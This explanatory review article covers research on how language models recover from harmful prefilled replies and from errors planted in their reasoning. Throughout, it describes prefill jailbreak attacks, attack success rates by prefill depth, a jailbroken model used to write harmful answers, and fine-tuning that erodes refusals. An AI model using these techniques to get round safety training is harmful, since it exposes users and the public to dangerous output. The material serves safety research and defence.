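# How language models recover from harmful openings and from corrupted reasoning put in their mouths

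## What an injected commitment is and how recovery from it is measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write by continuing text, including text they did not write. Someone who inserts words at the start of a model's reply, or partway through its reasoning, can therefore commit it to a course it would not otherwise have taken. Such text is an injected commitment. Researchers have studied two kinds, mostly separately. Safety researchers insert an opening that makes the model seem to have agreed to a harmful request, then check whether it still refuses. Researchers who study reasoning insert a mistake into the model's working, then check whether it still reaches the right answer. A model that refuses in the first case, or answers correctly in the second, has recovered.

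Recovering from a harmful opening and recovering from corrupted reasoning may not be the same skill. If they are, teaching a model to catch its arithmetic mistakes might also make it safer, and safety training might make it better at arithmetic. Otherwise, each needs its own training and tests.

### Where the inserted words go

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software draws one, appends it and runs the model again. If $q$ is the user's question and $o_t$ is the $t$-th token of the reply, each draw follows

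$$o_t \sim p(\,\cdot \mid q, o_1, \dots, o_{t-1}).$$

The computation in the formula is the same whether the model sampled $o_1, \dots, o_{t-1}$ itself or someone else typed them, although someone else's words may look unlike the model's own.

A model receives a whole conversation as one string of tokens. A chat template, a set of formatting rules that comes with the model, wraps each message in special markers that show where the user's or the model's turn begins and ends. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to the company's Transformers software library, explains that chat models, like all language models, "continue a sequence of tokens". To get a reply, software adds the marker that opens the model's turn, and the model continues from there. To insert a prefill, software adds that marker and some words but leaves the turn open, so the model continues from those words.

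Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, in a separately marked block before their final answer. A prefill can therefore go in either the reasoning or the reply. In the set-up that Hugging Face describes, prefilling the reply closes the reasoning block first, so the model can no longer think inside it, whereas prefilling the reasoning leaves the block open. A model with a harmful prefill in its reply may have lost the place where it would normally reconsider.

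As a harmless example of the first case, suppose an online bookshop tells its assistant never to reveal endings, and a customer asks who the murderer is. Someone starts the assistant's reply with "Of course! The murderer turns out to be" and lets the model continue. The model may supply the name, or it may break off and explain that it does not reveal endings. If the opening led into something dangerous instead of a spoiler, it would be a harmful prefill. For the second case, suppose a teacher buys 24 museum tickets at £7 each and pays a £12 booking fee, so the total is £168 plus £12, or £180. Someone starts the model's reasoning with "24 × 7 = 158". A model that builds on this corrupted reasoning answers £170. A model that recovers answers £180 and either points out the error (spoken correction) or does not mention it (silent correction).

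Anthropic once recommended prefilling to developers as a way to skip preambles or force a data format, in *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*. Its strongest public model, Claude Fable 5.2, now rejects any request with a prefilled reply, according to the *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. By default, it also rejects a request that returns the model's reasoning if someone has edited the conversation before it. Experiments that need full control of the text mostly use models whose weights anyone can download. Foreign text also reaches models through tool outputs, retrieved documents and the reasoning of other AI agents, as Jia and Mu (2026) note in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*.

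### The recovery rate

Take a prompt and a bad prefix, and give the model the first $k$ tokens of that prefix. The recovery rate is

$$R(k) = P(\text{good final answer} \mid \text{prompt, first } k \text{ inserted tokens}).$$

A "good" ending is a safe one after a harmful opening and a correct one after corrupted reasoning. $R(0)$ is the probability of a good ending with nothing inserted, and the recovery gap is $R(0) - R(k)$. Experimenters estimate these probabilities by having the model continue many times from the same point and counting the good endings. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, the model continues 100 times from each starting point. The wrong step in the sum comes between the 10th and the 40th token.

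| Inserted tokens (invented data) | Safe endings, harmful request | Correct endings, sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 80 |
| 10 | 60 | 95 |
| 40 | 25 | 50 |

At 40 tokens, the recovery rate is 0.25 for the harmful request and 0.50 for the sum, and the gaps are 0.71 and 0.30. $R(k)$ can be misleading without the gap. A weaker model that solves the sum 54 times in 100 without the insertion and 50 times with it has the same recovery rate of 0.50, but its gap is only 0.04 because the planted mistake barely affected it. With 100 continuations, the margin of sampling error for a rate near one half is about ten percentage points either way.

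The ten-token prefix in the middle row stops before the mistake, and its correct start makes the sum easier. A fairer comparison for the 40-token prefix would therefore be an error-free prefix of the same length. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) makes this comparison with 193 pairs of prefixes that differ only in one digit of the last step, and reports accuracy after the clean prefix minus accuracy after the corrupted one. If the invented model scored 97 after a clean 40-token prefix, its penalty would be 0.47, larger than the gap of 0.30. Harmful openings have no equivalent clean version, because an opening that already refuses would decide the outcome in advance, and it is hard to say what a neutral opening would be.

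Other studies use measures similar to $R(k)$. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, measure the gap between accuracy with and without an inserted thought. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) measures the length of the inserted prefix as a share of a wrong solution, from 10% to 90%, and samples 32 continuations at each length. It keeps only questions that every model under comparison sometimes gets right, since otherwise there would be nothing to recover. Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, took Qwen3-4B's failed solutions to competition problems and cut them at ten evenly spaced points. In the examples they show, the success rate stays high at early cuts, then drops sharply and stays low. Researchers have plotted similar depth curves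 for harmful openings.

### Early experiments with planted mistakes

Researchers planted mistakes in models' reasoning before they took an interest in recovery. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether a model's written reasoning produces its answer. They used a 175-billion-parameter assistant and eight multiple-choice tests. They replaced one sentence in each piece of reasoning with a mistaken version written by another model, let the assistant write the rest, and asked for its answer. If the answer never changes, it probably didn't depend much on the reasoning. Their summary score runs from 0, where mistakes never change the answer, towards 1. It was 0.07 for easy school science questions, 96% of which the assistant answered correctly without written reasoning, and 0.52 for algebra word problems, only 28% of which it answered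 correctly without written reasoning. The score is not quite a recovery rate, because it counts unchanged answers whether or not they were originally right.

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) studied models' own errors. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a number is prime. Both models committed to an answer in their first token more than 95% of the time. The answer was often wrong, and the models then supported it with false claims, such as an invented factorisation. When shown those claims alone in a new session, ChatGPT rejected 67% of them and GPT-4 87%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models made the claims because they fit the answers already given.

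In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) studied recovery by changing numbers in correct solutions to school word problems. They sorted the recoveries by hand according to whether the model mentioned the error. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B all recovered more often when the number was off by 101 than when it was off by 1. In a further test of GPT-4 alone, the model recovered most often when the correct number appeared earlier in the text and least often when the wrong number already appeared twice.

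Their main argument is a dissociation, a form of reasoning from neuropsychology in which two behaviours probably have different mechanisms if one intervention affects them differently. Larger errors gave GPT-4 more spoken recoveries and fewer silent ones. The reverse was roughly true for Claude 3 Opus, and both kinds rose for Llama 3. The differences are statistically solid, but they are weaker evidence for two mechanisms than they appear. A single error signal would also produce GPT-4's pattern if it led to a silent fix when weak and a spoken one when strong. Stronger evidence would be a double dissociation, in which one intervention changes only the first behaviour and another changes only the second. The same standard applies to claims that refusing and correcting a sum have different mechanisms.

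### Why the two cases are hard to compare

A model that fails to recover may never have known the answer, or it may have known it and not used it. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, separate the two by keeping only questions that a model solves unaided. Their strictest set contains mathematics questions that all 15 of their models solved in eight out of eight attempts. They then inserted into each model's reasoning a passage of its own reasoning about a different question. On the strictest set, the small Qwen3-1.7B reached the right answer 98.4% of the time. AM-Thinking-32B, the best of the 15 on ordinary mathematics benchmarks, did so only 33.4% of the time, which lack of knowledge cannot explain. The equivalent precaution for harmful prefills is to keep only requests that the model refuses without a prefill. Another check, used in the measure called the self-correction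 blind spot, is whether the model corrects the same mistake when a user states it.

Successes are ambiguous too, because a model can reach the right total by ignoring the inserted step and redoing the sum. *Steepest Paths First* names this as a rival explanation of its own results, along with memorised phrases of self-correction. When Jia and Mu altered one step in the model Gemma 2's solutions to school word problems, 94.5% of the continuations bypassed the change without comment and only 1.6% corrected it in words. Jia and Mu argue that making the model continue from the altered step, instead of asking for the answer in a new turn, keeps it from deriving the answer again. But the model can still see the question, and they attribute the high bypass rate to arithmetic shortcuts. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) hides the question, so that the model must answer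 from the corrupted reasoning alone. Even this control can fail, since reasoning often restates the problem. When a model refuses after a harmful opening, whether it reconsidered the opening or ignored it matters for claims about mechanism but not for safety in practice.

A safety-trained model seldom begins a harmful reply unprompted, so harmful prefills are nearly always written by someone else, while reasoning errors can be either planted or the model's own. *Self-ReSET* (2026) argues that fixed prefixes from outside cover only a narrow part of the unsafe states a model gets into by itself, and that those states shift as training proceeds. Careful design can make planted errors more like natural ones. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) uses six kinds of planted error, chosen after a diagnostic training run, including a wrong operator, a valid number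 in the wrong place and a missing step. Yee and colleagues also examined a sample of errors that models had made naturally and found similar behaviour, which suggests that results from planted errors carry over to natural ones, at least for word problems.

The main difference between the two cases is how they can end. The model has to work out the one right answer to a sum, but it can end a harmful reply at any point with a refusal, which takes no calculation and looks much the same whatever the request was. A model that refused everything would score a perfect $R(k)$ on harmful requests, which no stock sentence could do in mathematics, but it would be useless. A safety result therefore needs a check on overrefusal, the refusing of harmless requests. A model can also correct a wrong step and finish the task, but it can't remove harmful text already in its reply, so experimenters have to decide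 whether a refusal after three dangerous sentences still counts as good.

Recovery rates for arithmetic also vary by test. When Jia and Mu altered numbers or operators in its reasoning, Gemma 2 followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on school word problems and in 64.5% on a harder arithmetic test. We therefore learn very little from comparing a refusal rate of 40% with a correction rate of 60%. It is more useful to change something in the model and see whether both rates change.

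### Changing the model

Researchers can read or change a model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers that represent the text at each token. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property, such as harmfulness, from these numbers. Steering adds a direction to them, which is a fixed list of numbers chosen to push the model's state one way. Ablation removes a direction or switches off a component, usually by setting its output to zero. A probe shows only that information is present, while steering and ablation test whether it affects the model's behaviour. Jia and Mu, for example, trained probes that distinguished bypassing, correcting and following an error well above chance, but adding a single probe direction never switched the behaviour in 11,556 generations. Steering also needs controls. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) restored some refusals under a harmful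 prefill by adding a harmfulness direction, but a random direction of the same size produced a third to a half of the raw effect.

The other way is further training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers adjust the model's weights to make each next token of a set of example texts more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A common variant, GRPO, samples a group of answers to one question and favours those that score above the group's average. Reinforcement learning exposes the model to its own mistakes during training, while fine-tuning on flawless examples exposes it to none. Li and Goyal found that student models fine-tuned only on a teacher model's correct solutions still inherited the teacher's weakness at recovering, and that reinforcement learning improved recovery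 further where fine-tuning had levelled off.

### Three hypotheses

Models may have a single recovery mechanism that detects when the text has gone wrong, whether through harm or faulty reasoning, and corrects it. They may instead have two separate mechanisms, one that links harm to refusal and one that checks reasoning. A third possibility is that the same tendency to continue the text as it stands hinders recovery in both cases, but the model overcomes it in different ways. The bookshop assistant would then recover by declining and the ticket calculator by recalculating.

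| Hypothesis | Prediction for internal interventions | Prediction for training on one kind of recovery | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared mechanism | Both recovery rates move together | The other kind improves too | A double dissociation between refusing and correcting |
| Two separate mechanisms | Each rate moves alone | The other kind stays as it was | A direction found in one case that also governs the other, beyond random controls |
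| Common pull, separate ways out | Weakening the pull raises both rates; strengthening one way out raises one | The other kind improves only if training weakened the pull | Weakening the pull helps in one case only, though the model has a way out in both |

In the training column, general improvement can raise both rates without any shared mechanism, so a study needs a comparison model with the same amount of ordinary training. A model may also learn to use a phrase such as "wait, that is wrong" everywhere without recovering more often. A missing effect means little if the second rate was already close to 0 or 1.

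The third hypothesis has some early support. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, they found a few heads that favour safety and a few that favour continuation. Amplifying three continuation heads fivefold raised the attack success rate on one test set from 16% to 64%. However, they had used the same effect to identify these heads, classifying a head as a "continuation head" if switching it off made harmful replies rarer. They also did not test whether the same heads make a model stick to a planted error, such as a wrong sum.

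In mathematics, Jeon and colleagues cut failed solutions short and added an instruction, such as to try a different way. The instruction made almost no difference inside the model's own turn, but it raised the success rate substantially when placed in a new user turn. A pull within the model's own turn could explain this difference, but so could obedience, since chat training teaches models to do what users ask.

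This hypothesis is hard to test because it can explain almost any result. If training on one kind of recovery helps the other, the pull to continue the inserted text must have weakened, and if it doesn't help, the model has only changed how it escapes that pull. A test needs a measure of the pull that involves neither harm nor error. For instance, an experimenter could start a recipe in the middle of a reply about train times, count how often the model finishes the recipe, and see whether that number predicts recovery from harmful openings and corrupted reasoning.

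## Harmful openings of different lengths: how refusal fades as the reply goes on

Safety training mainly changes the model's probabilities for the first few tokens of a reply, which are the tokens a harmful prefill replaces. The change is enough to produce a refusal, but it leaves the probabilities for later tokens nearly as they were. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) called this shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*.

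### The first few tokens

Qi and colleagues compared chat models from the Llama-2 and Gemma families with their base models. A base model is trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions or refuse requests. Their test set, HEx-PHI, holds 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 graded each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

The chat models began nearly all their refusals with similar words. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the requests. Qi and colleagues therefore tried starting the base models' replies with a refusal. Without this opening, the Llama-2 base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests. When its reply began with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share fell to 2.1%. For the Gemma base model, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Safety training can therefore make a base model look safe just by teaching it to start a refusal, because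 the model can already continue one.

To see whether training takes this shortcut, they compared each pair of models token by token. They collected harmful answers to the same 330 requests from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, one that no longer refused. At each position $k$ they gave both models the request $x$ and the answer so far, $y_{<k}$, and measured how far apart the two sets of next-token probabilities were. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two agree exactly:

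$$D_k = \sum_v \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

Here $v$ runs over every possible next token. In both families $D_k$ was much higher over the first few tokens than later on.

By itself, this is weak evidence about safety, because earlier work cited by Qi and colleagues found that the differences made by chat training also shrank over the course of replies unrelated to safety. Stronger evidence comes from their behavioural test, in which they inserted the first $k$ tokens of each harmful answer and let the chat model continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never gave a harmful reply with nothing inserted, but it did so 42.1% of the time after five tokens and 57.0% after forty. The first five tokens therefore accounted for about three quarters of the increase seen at forty.

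In the same paper, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 88.9%, and the largest changes came in the first tokens. With a penalty that kept mainly the first five tokens close to their original probabilities, the same training raised the rate only to 4.6%. That result is for replies the model began itself, without an opening supplied by someone else.

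They attribute this to ordinary training, which rarely covers the middle of a harmful reply. People who write example replies don't start a harmful answer and then break it off. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal no longer produces harmful openings, so it isn't trained to recover from them. In an extreme case, training could set the probability of a harmful answer's first token to 0 and leave the probability of the rest, given that token, at 1. The whole answer then has probability $0 \times 1 = 0$, but anyone who types the first token into the model's reply gets the rest.

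### Training on replies that go wrong and turn back

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues tried adding the missing situations to the training data. Each safety recovery example starts as a triplet $(x, h, r)$ of a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. They cut $h$ after $k$ tokens and attach $r$ directly. For the bookshop assistant, an example might read "Of course! The murderer turns out to be I'm sorry, I don't reveal endings." Ordinary training data doesn't contain such sentences because nobody would write them.

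The model then minimises

$$\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,h,r),\,k}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}_{(x',y')}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big].$$

The first term trains the model to give the refusal a high probability after the harmful opening. The harmful tokens appear only as context, so the model isn't trained to write them. The second term uses harmless requests $x'$ with the model's own earlier answers $y'$, which keeps its ordinary behaviour from drifting. Qi and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2. They set $k$ to 0 half the time, which gives a normal refusal, and otherwise drew it uniformly from 1 to 100. They used only 256 triplets. They started from the finished chat model because Llama-2's original training pipeline isn't public.

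| Harmful replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat (%) | 5 tokens inserted | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before recovery training | 42.1 | 51.5 | 56.1 | 57.0 |
| After recovery training | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 4.5 |

The divergence from the base model also rose at later positions. On a general test of helpfulness, the model's win rate against an older model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The training also gave some protection against an attack that works only through the user's request, reducing its success rate on HEx-PHI from 36.5% to 18.4%.

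However, all of these test openings were shorter than the longest ones in training. A model could do this well by learning that it can refuse anywhere in the first hundred tokens, without learning anything about later text.

### Longer openings

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained three chat models to recover from harmful openings of exactly 50 tokens, then tested them by inserting openings of between 25 and 100 tokens.

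| Harmful replies after recovery training at 50 tokens (%) | 25 tokens inserted | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 3.8 | 9.0 | 13.2 | 20.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.3 | 4.2 | 20.6 | 29.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 7.1 | 13.5 | 22.0 | 22.6 |

The protection still works on longer openings, but less well. The change is sharpest in Llama-3.1, where harmful replies rise nearly fivefold as the opening grows from 50 to 75 tokens.

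Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested much longer openings, up to 2,500 tokens. They fine-tuned a GPT model to write harmful answers averaging more than 3,500 tokens. They then placed the first $d$ tokens of an answer at the start of another model's reply and searched the next 50 tokens it generated for a refusal phrase. On AdvBench, one of their four sets of harmful requests, chat models that refused nearly everything with no inserted text refused less than 10% of the time after 25 inserted tokens. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly but was below 25% at 100 tokens.

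Models with recovery training refused more often than those without it, but their refusal rate also fell as the harmful opening got longer. The paper reports that they refused about 40% of the time on average at 500 tokens. Gemma-2-9B-IT refused between 47% and 61% of the time with recovery training, depending on the test set, and at most 1.3% of the time without it. If the average weights the two recovery-trained models equally, the rate for the other one, Llama-2-7B, would be about 25%.

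These percentages can't be combined with the earlier ones into a single depth curve, because Zhang and colleagues counted refusals, whereas Qi and colleagues counted replies with the worst harm grade. A reply that drifts into harmless text, or refuses only after 60 tokens, fails the refusal test but may pass the harm test. Both studies still found that models recover less often as the harmful opening gets longer. Zhang and colleagues describe recovery training as an arms race, in which attackers can answer each increase in training depth with a longer insertion.

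Later fine-tuning can also weaken the effect of recovery training. Fifty steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions cut the recovery-trained Gemma-2's refusal rate after 100-token harmful openings from 90% to 10%. A late refusal also leaves the harmful text in the reply, so other researchers train models to emit a reset token that discards it.

In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested recent open-weight models from all the major families and found that they remain widely vulnerable to harmful prefills.

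### Re-inserting the start of the turn

Zhang and colleagues also found a way to restore refusals without training. Their method, Any-Depth Alignment, pauses a reply at regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens. On a side branch, it repeats the tokens that open the model's turn and lets the model write up to 20 more. If those contain a refusal, the software stops the reply and shows the refusal. Otherwise it discards the branch and the reply continues.

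At a depth of 500 tokens, Gemma-2-9B-IT's refusal rate rose from almost zero to between 79% and 94%. Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time on AdvBench at the same depth. The method works less well on models with weaker safety training, such as a small DeepSeek model.

A second version also branches off, but it passes the model's activations at the re-inserted tokens to a linear probe instead of generating text there. Zhang and colleagues had trained the probe to tell harmful replies from harmless ones. It detected nearly 100% of the harmful prefills at every depth up to 2,500 tokens, including in the DeepSeek model. On Gemma-2, it wrongly stopped only 0.4% of replies to XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

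The inserted tokens carry no information about the request, and the weights stay the same, so a model that refuses after them must already have had what it needed to recognise the harm. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model has an innate safety judgement that ordinary generation does not bring out.

This combines two claims. The first is that the model can judge the text when something prompts it to, and the evidence for this is strong. When asked whether its previous reply was harmful, Gemma-2 flagged at least 95% of the 500-token prefills. The second is that the model has already made this judgement while writing the harmful text, but the judgement has no effect. But the model may form that judgement only when it reaches the re-inserted tokens, which can draw on everything before them.

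The paper's measurements fit this second reading fairly well. Probes on the reply's last token did consistently worse than probes on the re-inserted tokens. As the harmful text got longer, the two kinds of reply became easier to separate at the re-inserted tokens and harder to separate at the reply's last token. In one traced example from Gemma-2, internal features linked to refusal stayed almost inactive throughout the harmful reply and became active only at the re-inserted tokens. This is only one example, and the tool that found the features was built for the base version of Gemma-2. Inactive refusal features also don't prove that the model failed to recognise the harm. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites later research that treats recognising harm and refusing as separate steps.

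Inserting a plain newline as a control gave the probe a much weaker signal than inserting any of the turn-opening tokens, so an interruption alone isn't enough to produce the stronger signal. But this control tested the probe's accuracy, not the refusals that the model writes. Those may return because chat models have learned to refuse at the start of a new turn, as shallow alignment would predict. A new turn also helped in the mathematics experiment by Jeon and colleagues.

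The probe's near-perfect scores should be read with more caution. According to the paper's appendix, its harmful training examples came from the jailbroken GPT model that also wrote the test prefills, while the harmless examples came from other collections. The probe could therefore score well by recognising that model's style of writing long, eager instructions. It can't be relying on that alone, because it also worked when Gemma-2 wrote the harmful text itself in response to disguised requests, cutting the average success rate of four attacks from 76.5% to 2.0%.

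One later result does suggest that the probe responds to the source of the text. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions, the probe still caught over 99% of the 100-token prefills, but on Gemma-2 it missed 44% of one kind of disguised request. Some of the replies it missed may have been harmless, since the count doesn't separate harmful replies from harmless ones. A better control would be to have the jailbroken GPT model write long, detailed, harmless instructions, for cooking or carpentry, and see whether the probe flags them.

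None of this affects the refusals that the models wrote after re-insertion, which involve no probe. The models can still judge the text after a long harmful opening. Finding out whether a judgement exists at each ordinary token would require experiments that change the activations there. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* found the same dependence on the inserted opening in base models with no safety training, so some of the failure looks like ordinary continuation.

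### Why the later tokens change so little

Qi and colleagues blamed the training data. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, propose instead that safety training reaches the later positions but is too weak there for the model to learn fully. Training adjusts the model's weights using a gradient, which gives the direction and size of each change. Bach and colleagues argue that early tokens get strong gradients because every later prediction depends on them, while a late token contributes only to its own prediction.

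Base-favoured tokens, which the base model gives a higher probability than the chat model does, are used as a sign of unfinished learning. Most are punctuation and formatting. After harmful openings, there were about 45 of them in the first three positions and 35 from the fifteenth on, compared with 30 and 25 for harmless requests.

These counts are hard to interpret. Probabilities sum to one, so whenever the two models differ, the base model must give some tokens a higher probability than the chat model does. The count is also highest at the start of the reply, where learning should be most complete. Bach and colleagues attribute the early tokens to competition between old and new preferences and the late ones to weak gradients, so the same measure represents two opposite conditions. Their comparison also paired a Llama-3.1 base model with a Llama-3 chat model.

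Their interventions are more convincing. They lowered the scores of tokens favoured by the base model while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was writing, and the share of harmful replies after a four-token prefill fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. They then built a similar penalty into training and tested it with longer prefills.

| Harmful replies after a prefill (%) | Before completion training | After |
|---|---|---|
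| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1 | 14.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9 | 44.3 |
| Qwen-3-8B-Instruct | 96.1 | 16.4 |

The method works, but its success doesn't show why alignment was shallow. On Llama-2, the recovery training of Qi and colleagues did almost as well in the same test, at 0.8%. Both methods train the model on positions that follow harmful text, so we would expect an improvement under either explanation.

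Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, denies that the learning is incomplete. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of the finished reply, given its first $t$ tokens. Young proves that the contribution of position $t$ to the gradient of expected harm is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

The covariance measures whether the choice of the next token affects how harmful the reply will be. If the first few tokens already determine that, $h_t$ is the same for every choice and the covariance is zero. Longer training wouldn't help, because the objective's best solution is shallow.

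The result is exact, but it doesn't quite imply that later behaviour stays the same. A model uses the same weights at every position, so a change driven by early tokens can also alter later ones. And if a harmful reply might still turn into a refusal, its outcome isn't fully decided, so the theory predicts a weak signal instead of none.

Young's solution is to penalize a model for failing to recover from harmful openings, which gives a theoretical basis for recovery examples. In the simplest case, the penalty adds an amount $\beta$ to the log-odds that the next token begins a refusal. If the base model would begin one with a probability of 1%, $\beta = 4$ raises that to about 36%. If the designer makes $\beta$ shrink by 1% per token, it falls to about 1.5 after 100 tokens, and the same 1% then rises to only 4%. The guarantee covers only the kinds of opening included in training, so it does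 not extend to a 500-token prefill if training stopped at 100.

Lyu and colleagues give a third explanation, based on the model's tendency to continue a reply as it began. Once a refusal has begun, the base model already predicts the rest of it well, so training has little error left to correct. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, both in refusals and in harmful answers. The larger errors at the first tokens would also explain why Qi and colleagues found the largest gradients there when they fine-tuned on harmful answers. Lyu and colleagues' mathematical proof is less secure because it assumes probabilities close to 1. They describe the measured values as around 0.5, where the bound is too loose to guarantee small gradients.

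A control in the same study provides the most useful evidence for choosing between these accounts. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the same harmful requests and refusals but left out the harmful openings. The model still gave harmful replies 75.3% of the time after 25 inserted tokens and 84.3% after 100, compared with 3.8% and 20.9% when training included the openings. Extra safety training without the openings did very little, which favours the view that training lacked the right situations over the view that it stopped too early. This evidence comes from one small dataset, though, and nobody has shown what a much longer training run would do.

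Lyu and colleagues add that depth alone is not enough, because harmful text can appear anywhere in a reply, even after a safe beginning. *ShallowDefend* (2026) instead keeps the safety decision early by training a model to write an assessment and then a decision before it replies. The changes from training spread across the assessment, peak near the decision and fade afterwards. The rest of the reply therefore stays close to that of the model before this training, and its safety depends on the model having written the assessment itself.

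## What happens inside a model after a harmful opening

A model that continues a harmful opening may have stopped recognising the request as harmful, or it may recognise the harm and continue anyway. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Alex Kwon, an independent researcher, tried to distinguish these possibilities by reading and changing a model's activations. Most experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model. Kwon took harmful requests from AdvBench, began each reply with the same short phrase of agreement, and counted refusals by searching the continuation for stock refusal phrases.

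### The harm reading at the end of the prompt

The model refused every harmful request without the inserted phrase, but only 3% with it. Kwon also trained a probe to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones using the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the reply starts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the harmful requests that the model answered scored 0.975 on average, and harmless requests scored 0.055.

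The inserted phrase could not have changed these scores, because the activations at each token in this kind of model depend only on that token and the ones before it. The phrase comes after the prompt, so the activations at the end of the prompt are identical with and without it. The probe does show that the model strongly represents the request as harmful, which a small model might not have done. For the same reason, prefills cannot affect a safety monitor that reads activations at this point, but they also cannot affect a filter that checks the user's request before the model replies. The probe's scores also depend on wording, averaging 0.97 on AdvBench but only 0.49 on harmful requests from XSTest, which are phrased differently.

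The model might still comply mainly with the requests it reads as less harmful. Kwon couldn't test this with the full-strength phrase, because the model answers nearly every request after it. With a weaker opening, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered the rest. In a random pair of one refused and one answered request, the refused one has the higher harm score 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer. Prompt length and the number of alarming words predicted refusal no better than chance. Although 70 requests is a small sample, how harmful the model reads a request to be seems to influence whether it refuses, and a strong enough opening outweighs that influence.

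These findings all concern the prompt. The experiments with re-inserted turn markers didn't establish whether the model also evaluates the text at each ordinary token of its reply, and Kwon's attempt to follow the harm reading into the reply doesn't settle the question. The harmful opening lowered the reading at the first position of the reply from 2.80 to 0.22, but a harmless, unrelated opening lowered it further, to −0.82, so the number mostly reflects which words are at that position.

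### Putting the harm signal back

If the model's internal representation of harm contributes to refusal, adding it during the reply should bring refusals back. To test this, Kwon added the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests to the activations in a middle layer, over the inserted words and the next 18 tokens.

| Where Kwon added the harm direction | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 3 |
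| Whole stretch | 41 |
| First half | 42 |
| Second half, at double strength | 6 |
| First token only | 9 |

Adding the direction over the whole stretch at half strength restored no refusals, so there seems to be a threshold. The results with random directions also showed that part of the effect is general disturbance.

A more drastic version of the test shows why such controls matter. When Kwon replaced the entire activation at the start of the reply with the average for harmful requests, refusals rose to 100%. Replacing it with the average for harmless requests also raised them to 100%. Disrupting the model's continuation of the inserted opening was enough to make it refuse, whichever average was used.

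Kwon concludes that the opening takes hold in an early window of the reply, but only the first half of the stretch contains the inserted words. When Kwon changed only the tokens that the model generated, refusals never rose above 3%, even for the earliest tokens. Adding the direction to the inserted words and the first token gave a refusal rate of 10%, and extending it through the first half gave 57% in the same run. The direction therefore has to be present at the inserted words and continue for several tokens after them. The length of the opening also matters, since the same dose restored 86% of refusals after a one-word opening and at most 12% after a long, detailed one.

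The next test used the model's own refusing state. Kwon averaged the activations over the early tokens of replies in two conditions, refusing without the inserted phrase and complying with it, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$d = \bar{h}_{\text{refusing}} - \bar{h}_{\text{complying}}$$

Kwon computed the vector $d$ from 260 harmful requests and tested it on 100 others. Adding it over the first half of the reply raised refusals from about zero to 74%, while a random vector of the same size restored none. On harmless requests with the same opening, adding $d$ raised refusals only from 12% to 18%. In Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, the same intervention restored 69% of refusals, and a random vector restored 2%.

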